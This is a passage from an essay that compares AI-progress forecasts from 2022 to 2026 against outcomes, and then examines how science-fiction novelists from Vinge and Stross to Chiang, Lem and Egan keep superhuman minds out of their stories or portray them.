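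Both groups, however, were far too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000. A forecaster who cannot tell which technologies will advance quickly, and so predicts moderate progress for all of them, would underestimate some and overestimate others.

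The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which suits such rules. The institute also found almost no link between accuracy on these questions and people's views about dangers later in the century, so we can't yet use a good three-year record to decide whom to believe about 2100.

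One of the open questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who followed AI closely did much better over one year. In a survey around the start of 2025, 421 readers of the website AI Digest forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts with what happened. The starting values below include the scores that OpenAI announced for its o3 model around the time the survey opened.

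| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
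| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Some readers saw a starting score of only 2% for FrontierMath because the organizers updated the figures several weeks after opening the survey.

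The forecasters did worse on AI's effects than on its abilities, and they erred in both directions. They expected about half the revenue that the companies reached and about three times the actual level of public concern. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the $30.4 billion that the companies reached.

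The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much useful help to someone with only basic training in biology. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected them later, so here too, short-range results did not settle a long-range disagreement.

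For someone trying to picture life a few years from now, errors in forecasting AI's effects are more worrying than errors in forecasting its benchmark scores. It would help a novelist much more to know who will be rich and what people will be afraid of than to know that a model will score 40% on FrontierMath.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala warned in 2012 that some kinds of progress are much harder to date than others. They contrasted "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, with insight, which takes a new idea. People can estimate grind fairly well, as when a studio gives the release date of a video game. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They asked how anyone would estimate the time needed to prove it, which mathematicians seldom tried to do.

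In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters. Its experts put a 60% chance on AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize.

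On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

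The panel's experts had correctly favored a proof by their deadline, and a forecast of 60% gives a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But the proof came 14 years early. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. For this to reach 60% in 15 years, f must be about 6%, which gives less than a one-in-ten chance by November 2026. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have put more of the probability in later years, and so even less on 2026.

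Shorter-range forecasts about mathematics and software also had trouble. In mid-January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. With about five months of the year left, after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the blog judged that this forecast had clearly failed, though a closer look made the verdict less certain. Another forecast in the same set, about the length of software tasks AI could do, already looked too cautious by early March.

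The timing of mathematical discoveries might eventually become easier to predict. If AI systems can produce new ideas at a rate that depends mainly on computing power, some of what Armstrong and Sotala called insight would become grind. Forecasters could then extend a trend in computing power, as they have long done with chips, although they still wouldn't know what the ideas would be.

### Dates that moved in 2026

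The expert panel answered a new set of questions between April 20 and May 11, 2026. One was about the 80% time horizon, a measure used by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the increase that the panel expected by the end of the year.

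The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel raised its estimate of AI's importance. The panel rated AI on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. In nine months, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

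The panel still expected AGI to be a long way off. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

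The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expected everything much sooner. One milestone it tracks is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident.

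Less than three months later they changed their minds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated November 10, covered a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than his colleagues, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought it likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

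Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

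This failure is less certain than the olympiad one, because nobody can look up the true speed of research as they can a medal result. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI's contribution would be only about a 1.2-times speed-up, which is much easier to reconcile with the August model. METR published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that its calculations might contain errors, though probably not any that would change the main conclusion. Its simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

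In November the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

In 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Nobody had built it by 2005, and he could still prove right. If the AI Futures Project is right, it will arrive about three years before his range ends. If the panel's median expert is right, Vinge was probably wrong by decades, since the panel's AGI only has to outperform very good professionals and he meant a mind beyond the best human thinkers. Armstrong and Sotala's method reduces his range to a single date, 2017, which was 24 years away when he wrote. About a third of the experts in their collection also gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead. If Vinge turns out to be right, it will be hard to tell how much of that was insight into AI and how much was the common habit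 of placing it about two decades away.

### Is it a wall or a bias?

If forecasters simply expect AI to advance too slowly, nearly all their errors should be in the same direction, and they could improve by moving every date earlier. Near a limit on what can be predicted, forecasts would miss in both directions by growing amounts, so moving every date earlier would not help.

Much of the error in past forecasts looks like a bias toward underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, as did Todd himself. Those who expected too much were mostly the leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected what these leaders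 promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Superforecasters also seem to have learned from their mistakes, which suggests that a limit on what anyone can predict was not the only cause of their errors. In 2022 they gave much lower odds to AI progress than the experts did. By spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

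But a fixed correction would not have worked for the AI Futures Project. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario AI 2027, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November they believed that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. If they had responded to the first result by making all their dates later, their date for the speed-up would have been even further off. A fixed correction would not have worked for the population formula either, because its figures were too low for about 30 years and then far too high.

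The horizon model allows for an effect between a bias and an absolute limit on prediction. If AI research is going twice as fast, a forecaster who could once see three years of it ahead would now see a year and a half, and that distance would stay the same as long as the pace held. The panel's forecast of time horizons and the AI Futures Project's August model both failed within weeks or months, which could reflect a shrinking horizon or just a few unlucky forecasts. Nobody has asked the same questions about AI the same number of years ahead in each decade, so there is no way to measure whether accuracy has fallen. The experts of 2022 and the newsletter readers of 2025 were different people who answered different questions over different periods.

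In most of these cases, forecasters had the right event in mind but the wrong date. The 2022 tournament included a question about an olympiad gold medal, and the panel had one about the Millennium Prize Problems. This is partly because someone in a tournament has to think of an event before anyone can give it a probability. An event that nobody had imagined would not appear in the scores. Vinge cared most about such surprises, but he expected them after superhuman minds arrived, and all of these forecasts came due before then.

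### Machines as forecasters

The horizon could also move outwards if forecasters improved, and some forecasters are now AI systems. In September 2026, AI took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small that spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

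If bots only match human forecasters, the horizon stays where it was, although bots can answer far more questions than people have time for. If they become much better than people, the number of years gained will depend on how the rate of change grows. In the horizon model, suppose a forecaster 30 years before T could foresee twice as much change. Their horizon would move from 20.6 years to about 32 if the rate of change doubled every 20 years, but only from 19 years to 26 if the rate followed 1/(T − t). Where events are chaotic, as in Heninger's pinball example, even enormous improvements in forecasting would extend the horizon only slightly.

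The contests also covered only a few months, and a bot that equals the best humans at forecasting elections or prices over a summer might be no better than they are at forecasting 20 years ahead. Vinge's Principle applies to machines too, so a bot built in 2026 could not predict the exact choices of a much smarter mind built in 2030. Another mind built in 2030 might do better, but people would have to take its forecasts on trust, as a weak chess player must trust a program's verdict on a position without seeing why it is right.

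## How do novelists keep superhuman minds out of the story?

According to Vinge's Law, a character cannot be much smarter than the author. If so, no novelist can convincingly show a superhuman mind making a choice. Most writers plan their stories so that they don't need such a scene.

Vinge's first list of ways to keep superhuman minds out of a story appears in the same 1987 passage as Campbell's rejection letter. A writer can keep supermen offstage, show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or show them in disguise, as Campbell did in a story called "The Idealists". Vinge added one that Campbell had never mentioned to him, the senile superman, which he had seen in an episode of the television comedy *Quark*. The child is not yet smarter than the author, the senile superman no longer is, and the superman in disguise has a reason to act like everyone else. These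 devices work only for a while, because the children grow up and the disguised supermen are eventually revealed.

In notes he added in 2003 to his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or keeping them at a safe distance. He thought one could classify space adventure stories by which trick the author used. He also told the interviewer Blaschke that in hard science fiction you can often see the author introducing something so that the background "remains intelligible".

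Some of these tricks depend on a claim about the world that could turn out to be true, so the novel is also an argument about the future. For others, the author gives no reason that could hold outside the story.

### Jumping over the event

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge takes his characters past the Singularity without letting them see it. They travel in bobbles, mirrored spheres in which time stops, so someone who spends a thousand years in one experiences no time passing.

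At some point in the 23rd century, everyone outside the bobbles vanishes. The people inside emerge at various later dates onto an empty Earth. Fifty million years later, only about 300 people are left. Yelén and Marta Korolev, who have the most advanced technology, have spent that time collecting survivors, hoping to gather enough to restart civilization. When the whole settlement jumps forward together, someone tampers with the Korolevs' computers so that Marta stays outside, and she dies alone long before the others come out. Yelén asks Wil Brierson, a policeman from an earlier period, to find the killer. The diary Marta writes on the deserted planet turns out to be the key to solving the murder. In Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009), the novelist Jo Walton says she never tires of the diary.

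Brierson also has humanity's disappearance to think about. Some characters believe that aliens killed everyone, and others believe that humanity turned into something else and left. One survivor has spent much of 9,000 years exploring the galaxy and has found two other civilizations that vanished in the same way, but no proof of the cause. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* favors the second explanation, which Vinge never confirms, and compares the Earth to "an abandoned playground".

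Vinge does let the reader see progress accelerate toward the Singularity by comparing survivors who entered their bobbles at different dates. Those who entered later brought better equipment, and near the end even a small difference in date makes a large difference in what they own. The last to enter have machines that act as extensions of their own minds, and each has more weapons than a whole 20th-century country.

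The bobble is purely a plot convenience, and so is the way everybody disappears at once and leaves nothing behind that explains why. If any posthumans had stayed on Earth, Vinge would have had to describe them when the survivors came out of their bobbles. His 1993 paper expects a messier result, in which some people remain unaltered and posthumans find uses for minds of human quality.

In its review of *Marooned in Realtime*, Publishers Weekly complained that at times the setting could be "any Silicon Valley suburb", with class divisions based on technology. The description is fair, and the familiarity is partly intentional. The novel is set fifty million years from now, but Vinge and his readers can still understand the characters because all of them left before the Singularity.

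### Putting a god in the past

Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) also places the event before the story begins, but the mind it produced is still around. In the late 21st century, an AI that calls itself the Eschaton removes nine-tenths of the human population from Earth in an instant. People later discover that it sent the missing people back in time and settled them on planets across thousands of light-years. After that it mostly leaves humans alone. Its one rule is that nobody may use time travel near it, and it destroys civilizations that try, since they might change the history that led to its existence.

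The plot begins when telephones fall from the sky onto a colony of the New Republic, a state that keeps most of its subjects at a 19th-century level of technology. The phones come from the Festival, a traveling civilization of minds that run on computers. It offers anyone who picks one up whatever they want in exchange for telling it something it doesn't know. The old economy collapses within days. The New Republic takes this for an invasion and sends a battle fleet, planning to use a loop through time to surprise the enemy. Two people from Earth, on board for their own reasons, try to stop the fleet before it provokes the Eschaton.

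In the online discussion *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003), Stross called the Eschaton "a tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity". It also let him include the faster-than-light ships that space opera needs. Under relativity, such ships could travel into the past, but the Eschaton stops people from using them to create paradoxes.

Readers can follow what the Eschaton does because it wants to survive. Because of instrumental convergence, we would expect this of a mind with almost any goal, so Stross can give it a believable motive without knowing what else it wants. He also has it employ a human engineer, who delays the fleet by putting a 16-microsecond error into its navigation software. It is hard to see why a mind that moved billions of people in an instant would need him. Perhaps it prefers to interfere quietly, but more likely Stross included him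 because the human characters would otherwise have little to do.

The Festival is a better solution. None of its members ever appears, and Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity! Singularity Sky by Charles Stross* likens it to a genie that grants exactly what you wish for, whatever the consequences. Much of the upheaval on the planet therefore starts with a human wish, and for that part Stross only has to imagine what people would ask for. The rest comes from groups that travel with the Festival, some of which treat the planet as material for art or turn people into zombies.

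When asked how plausible the novel was, Stross answered "not very". He objected to its faster-than-light travel and its reliance on a powerful force that happens to keep the universe suitable for people. Paul Lucas, who reviewed it for Strange Horizons, noted that controlling gravity would probably change a society as much as AI or molecule-sized machines would, yet Stross mentions gravity control only in passing and spends pages on the consequences of the tiny machines. An author who limits one technology usually has to keep several others from having any effect. Stross wrote one sequel and then gave up on the setting, which he thought his own mistakes had broken.

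### Stopping the technology

Other writers prevent the Singularity from happening in their stories. Vinge told Blaschke that one obvious method was "an incredibly big disaster", which leaves people with a mixture of old and new technology that an author can describe. He used the same idea in 1983 when he joked about needing a nuclear war.

A novelist can use a disaster to delay the Singularity, but Vinge didn't think the delay would last long in reality if anyone survived. In his 1998 replies to Hanson's commenters, he agreed with Sandberg that even the use of weapons of mass destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress. Survivors would also know what was possible. In Vinge's *The Children of the Sky* (2011), Ravna is stranded among aliens with medieval technology. As he explained in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, she has a library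 containing thousands of years of work by hobbyists on how to get from there to spaceflight, and she uses it to skip whole stages of the history of technology.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) keeps superhuman minds out of the story with a ban on thinking machines. More than 10,000 years before the story opens, people rose up against the machines in a war called the Butlerian Jihad, and their descendants still treat building one as a crime against religion. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* traces the name to Samuel Butler, who imagined machines taking over in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The ban lets Herbert set the story in a galaxy of dukes, emperors and hand-to-hand fighting.

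People could really try a ban, unlike bobbles, but Vinge argued in 1993 that no ban would hold. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would be true even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

Herbert's version is especially hard to believe because the ban lasts so long. Suppose the chance that someone breaks the ban and gets away with it is only one in a thousand each year. The ban then has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Herbert's answer is that belief, as well as law, enforces the ban, so few people want to break it. But the belief has to survive on thousands of planets, and one group of unbelievers could be enough to end the ban.

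Herbert's ban also covers only machines. It would probably leave open two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, since people could still improve the brain biologically and might find ways to link themselves together. *Dune* takes the biological route. A secretive order of women has spent generations breeding for a man with superhuman powers, and the hero, Paul Atreides, turns out to be that man. Herbert therefore does put a superhuman in the story, but like Vinge's child, Paul is still young when the book opens, at 15, and acquires his powers as it goes along.

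### The Zones of Thought

Vinge's most elaborate trick is in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the galaxy is divided into nested regions called the Zones of Thought. How intelligent a mind can be and how fast anything can travel depend on the zone.

| Zone | Where it lies | What is possible there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unthinking Depths | The core of the galaxy | Not even human-level thought |
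| Slow Zone | Around the core, and including Earth | Human minds and ordinary computers, but no human-level AI and no travel faster than light |
| Beyond | Farther out | Faster-than-light travel, antigravity and human-level AI |
| Transcend | The outermost region | Superhuman minds, known as Powers |

Vinge told Gizmodo that the Zones turn the Singularity into something in space instead of time. If everyone alive passed through it together on a certain date, an author would have no one left to write about. Because the Zones give it a location, some civilizations can cross the border while others stay in the Beyond, trade with one another and tell stories about the neighbors who left. One character, quoted in *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews*, compares the lower Zones to an ocean and their inhabitants to "creatures that swim in the abyss".

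The story begins when human researchers at the edge of the Transcend wake the Blight, a hostile Power that has slept for five billion years. It starts to absorb civilizations by the million. One ship escapes, carrying a weapon called Countermeasure, and crashes near the bottom of the Beyond, on the planet of the Tines, doglike animals that are intelligent only in packs. Ravna, a librarian, sets out to reach the ship before the Blight does. Countermeasure finally expands the Slow Zone outward until it covers the Blight, which cannot function there.

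Vinge also uses the older tricks here. He described the Blight to Gizmodo as "a bottom feeder", one of the few Powers that try to make a living at the border, so the plot's most important superhuman mind is a second-rate one. Another Power refuses to help the humans. Vinge paraphrased its reasons as those of a homeowner who doesn't want a shooting match with a neighbor who is poisoning the plants. If a Power can explain itself in those terms, either it is simplifying its reasons for human listeners or Vinge has written it as a simpler mind than it is supposed to be.

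Vinge never claimed that the Zones were realistic. They rest on what he called a magical assumption, and in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009) he described the idea as "just a fiction to make these stories possible". It would explain the real puzzle of why we see no advanced civilizations near Earth, since such civilizations could exist only farther out. Within the story, the Zones may have a superhuman cause. The characters have many theories about who divided up the galaxy and why, but no answer. In his 1998 replies, Vinge used the Zones as an example of an intelligence so strange that people might take it for a force of nature.

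Jo Walton considers the Singularity "completely kooky", but in *A Finite Future* (Walton, 2011) she credits Vinge's belief in it for one of the best settings in science fiction. Because of that belief, he had to work hard to find room for people with spaceships, and she compares this to how the limits of verse form helped Frost and Keats.

### When the dreams fail

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) uses the same physics but takes place about 30,000 years earlier, entirely within the Slow Zone. Its characters have never heard of the Zones. They know only that after thousands of years of trying, nobody has built a thinking machine or traveled faster than light, and they call such hopes the Failed Dreams. Everything they observe would look the same in a universe without Zones where human-level AI was impossible. Vinge said in Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999) that the book shows what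 the universe would be like "if the technological optimists are not right".

In Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, two human fleets arrive at a planet whose spiderlike inhabitants are just inventing modern technology. One belongs to the Qeng Ho, traders who travel between stars slower than light, and the other to the Emergents, who own slaves. The Emergents attack, and both sides lose the ability to go home, so the survivors have to wait in orbit until the Spiders build an industry that can repair their ships. Because they have no AI, the Emergents run their systems with people altered by a process called Focus, which makes them care about nothing except their assigned work. In his 1993 paper, Vinge had feared that posthumans would use human-quality minds as components in much this way, with a dedication that we would consider insane.

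The traders' software is thousands of years old, and new programs sit on top of layers of earlier ones. Their experts are called "programmer-archaeologists" because digging up an old program is often easier than writing a new one. The societies on their planets also keep collapsing. Vinge explained to Prometheus (1999), a newsletter for libertarian science fiction fans, how this could happen to a rich, well-educated society without a war or an invasion. People keep making everything more efficient, as companies do when they stop holding spare stock, until there is so little slack that a small breakdown spreads. Interest groups also win special rules for themselves, which makes the society less able to adapt.

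When asked whether this pessimism was realistic or a storytelling device, he said it was both. He thought that if hardware stopped improving, even a very pleasant society might not be able to last indefinitely.

Vinge suggested that progress might stall because the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, an idea he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. If hardware doubles in power every two years, it becomes a million times more powerful in about 40 years. Doubling the software effectiveness reached by then requires hardware a million million times more powerful than at the start, which takes another 40 years. The next doubling takes 80 years, and the one after that 160. Progress never quite ends, but large projects keep failing and no superhuman mind emerges. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he hadn't said how to measure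 effectiveness. Thorstad's argument that exponential growth in computing power brings only linear gains has the same mathematical form.

In 1998 Vinge suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If people kept building large systems by conventional software engineering, with every step determined in advance, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems became less predictable and more like living things, the Singularity was probably on its way. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which their developers train on data instead of programming line by line. By Vinge's test, the Slow Zone is now a less likely picture of our future than it was when he wrote the book. This kind of test works for the Slow Zone, but not for a bobble, because the novel gives a specific cause for the absence of superhuman minds.

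### Watching from below

The remaining method is to let the Singularity happen during the story and tell it through a character who doesn't take part. Vinge did this with the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!".

In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), the Earth drifts out of a region of space that slows down nerve cells, and every creature with a brain becomes more intelligent. One of the main characters, Archie Brock, is a farmhand with an intellectual disability. He rises to roughly the level of an ordinary person before the change, which Anderson could describe from experience, while the people around him go far beyond it. The physics resembles Vinge's Zones. Vinge told *Prometheus* that Anderson had been a great influence on him, and he dedicated *A Deepness in the Sky* to Anderson. The physics in both writers' books is a convenience for the story, but Brock's situation is realistic, because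 a general rise in intelligence would leave some people behind, and they would need to find a way to live.

In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), a biologist makes cells from his own blood intelligent and injects himself with them. They multiply, spread to other people and take over most of North America. Vinge used Bear's original short story as his example of a hard takeoff, in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours. In the novel, a few people are immune, and the reader sees the altered cities through their eyes. Their immunity seems contrived for the plot, since cells that can rebuild a continent could presumably deal with a few exceptions.

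Ted Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000), a story about a page long, first appeared in the scientific journal *Nature* and takes the form of an editorial from a journal of the future. Genetic modification has produced "metahumans", whose science is so far ahead that ordinary researchers can no longer discover anything new. Human scientists instead interpret the metahumans' publications and take apart their inventions to try to work out the principles behind them.

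This is close to Vinge's mild 1998 claim that progress made by superhuman minds would be harder to understand than past progress. If metahumans exist, it also requires very little else that is unlikely.

Chiang achieves this plausibility by leaving out characters and plot, which are most of what people read novels for. Because the story is written as an editorial, it can refer to a metahuman discovery without saying what it is. A novelist who wrote 400 pages about those scientists would eventually have to describe one of the discoveries.

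## Can a story follow its characters through the Singularity?

Chiang (2000) ends his metahuman editorial by hoping for a therapy that would gradually raise ordinary minds to the metahuman level. His earlier story "Understand" (1991) is narrated by a man who receives a similar treatment, so Chiang had to show the man's thoughts.

Under Vinge's Law, a character cannot be much smarter than the author, which limits any author who tries to follow characters through the Singularity. Vinge wrote that the best writers could do was creep up on the Singularity and "hang ten at its edge", like a surfer with ten toes over the front of the board.

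### Ways round Vinge's Law

Yudkowsky thinks an author can break the law a little, and he explained how in a series of Tumblr posts. *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* (katydee, 2014) recommended the posts to readers of the website LessWrong.

An author can make a hero seem smarter by planting the solution in advance. If the hero needs a rope in chapter 20, the author can go back and leave one in chapter 3, whereas the hero has to realize on the spot that the rope will do. The author can also choose the puzzles, so that the hero seems able to cope with anything but meets only problems she can solve. Finally, the author can declare that a good idea works the first time, even if it's a plan with ten steps, each 80% likely to succeed, which in life would work about one time in nine.

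Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup* (2024), a murder mystery set in an empire that alters people's bodies and minds, shows how far an author can get by planting clues. Its investigator, Ana Dolabra, seldom leaves her rooms and relies on reports from an assistant who has been altered to forget nothing. Readers get the same reports, but Ana reaches the answer first because Bennett knew it when he wrote the clues.

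Yudkowsky says that these tricks let an author give a character more intelligence than the work put in, but that "You cannot get something for nothing." Not every writer plans so carefully. According to a comment on katydee's post, Wildbow, who wrote several very long web serials, responded to the guide with "I dunno, I just do what feels natural."

Novelists can portray a faster mind much more easily than a deeper one. The novelist Larry Niven has observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but that superhumanly intelligent characters are still very hard to write. If an author spends 1,000 hours on a puzzle that the character solves in ten seconds, the character is thinking 360,000 times as fast as the author, and readers can check the solution because the author found it. This is enough to portray weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs faster.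 To portray a mind of a higher kind, the author would need a solution that no human could find in any amount of time.

The aliens in Niven's novel *Protector* (1973), called protectors, see the best course of action so quickly that they have almost no free will, and they want to protect their descendants. A reader who knows this goal can guess roughly what they will do, much as Yudkowsky could guess where his friend's car was going.

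### "Understand"

Writers had usually described superhuman minds from outside. A journalist narrates J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which is about a village boy of enormous intelligence. In an essay that (Roughly) Daily excerpts, Chiang writes that critics generally consider the novel the first fictional treatment of the subject.

The narrator of "Understand" is Leon Greco, whom David's Book World describes as a holographic designer revived from a deep coma by "hormone K". The hormone repairs his damaged neurons and, unexpectedly, makes him more intelligent. According to Rec League's *Understand*, he gains control of his bodily functions, sees connections everywhere and invents a language to help him think. He escapes the government agents pursuing him, then discovers that another patient has had the same treatment. The two fight, and the other man kills Leon with a single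 word, which combines harmless-looking perceptions he had earlier planted in Leon's memory.

While Leon is only somewhat cleverer than the people chasing him, readers can follow his plans and see why they work, but later they have to take his word for it. Chiang describes what the new language does for Leon, but he has to tell the story in English, and he can only assert that a word could destroy a mind, not explain how. A Bowdoin College course essay, *Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang's "Understand"*, also disputes the science of how the hormone makes Leon so intelligent. Still, Leon's ascent is gradual enough that readers see him pass their own level, so they can believe he has kept going.

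### A machine that lectures

Most of *Golem XIV*, by the Polish novelist Stanislaw Lem, consists of lectures by a computer. Lem published the first part in 1973 and the full version in 1981. In the book, the US military builds a series of ever more intelligent machines to plan its wars, but the fourteenth loses interest in war and ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists.

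In its first lecture, which is about humanity, Golem argues that an organism is only the means by which a genetic code gets copied, and that evolution was never directed toward producing better animals. Single cells that lived on sunlight already copied their code very well. Everything since, including the brain, came from copying errors that happened to survive. Lem had given his machine an excellent idea, but it was one that humans could have. Three years after he published it, the biologist Richard Dawkins made a related argument in *The Selfish Gene*.

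Lem explains that people can understand the lectures because Golem is talking down to them. It adopts a personality only because people find one easier to talk to. A more advanced machine, Honest Annie, doesn't talk to people at all. In a later lecture Golem describes possible minds above its own, separated by gaps that a mind can cross only by giving up what it was. Eventually Golem falls silent too. Like Vinge, Lem keeps his greatest minds offstage, but he has Golem describe where they stand in relation to its own.

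### Posthumans who show their work

Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) can follow its posthuman characters because they reason much as we do. Most of them are programs running on computers near the end of the 30th century, and they think about 800 times as fast as people with bodies. The opening chapter traces one of them, Yatima, step by step from a seed of code to the first moment of self-awareness.

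Yatima then learns mathematics, including the Gauss–Bonnet theorem. The theorem is that the total curvature of a closed surface depends only on how many holes go through it. With g holes, the total is 2π × (2 − 2g). A sphere has no holes, so its total is 4π. Denting it adds equal amounts of positive and negative curvature, so the total stays the same. A doughnut has one hole, so its total is always zero. A patient reader can check this and understand exactly what the posthuman understood.

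Egan's characters have better memories than we do, far more time and the ability to edit their own minds. Posthumans may be like this if Hanson is right that humans have already crossed the threshold that matters. But if Vinge's higher kind of mind is possible, Egan has left it out. Even the most advanced beings in the novel, aliens whom Yatima follows through trillions of universes, never appear.

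### Three generations of one family

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows the Macx family while machines dismantle the solar system around them. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) calls it "the quintessential novel of the Singularity genre". The novel began as nine linked stories that *Asimov's Science Fiction* published between 2001 and 2004.

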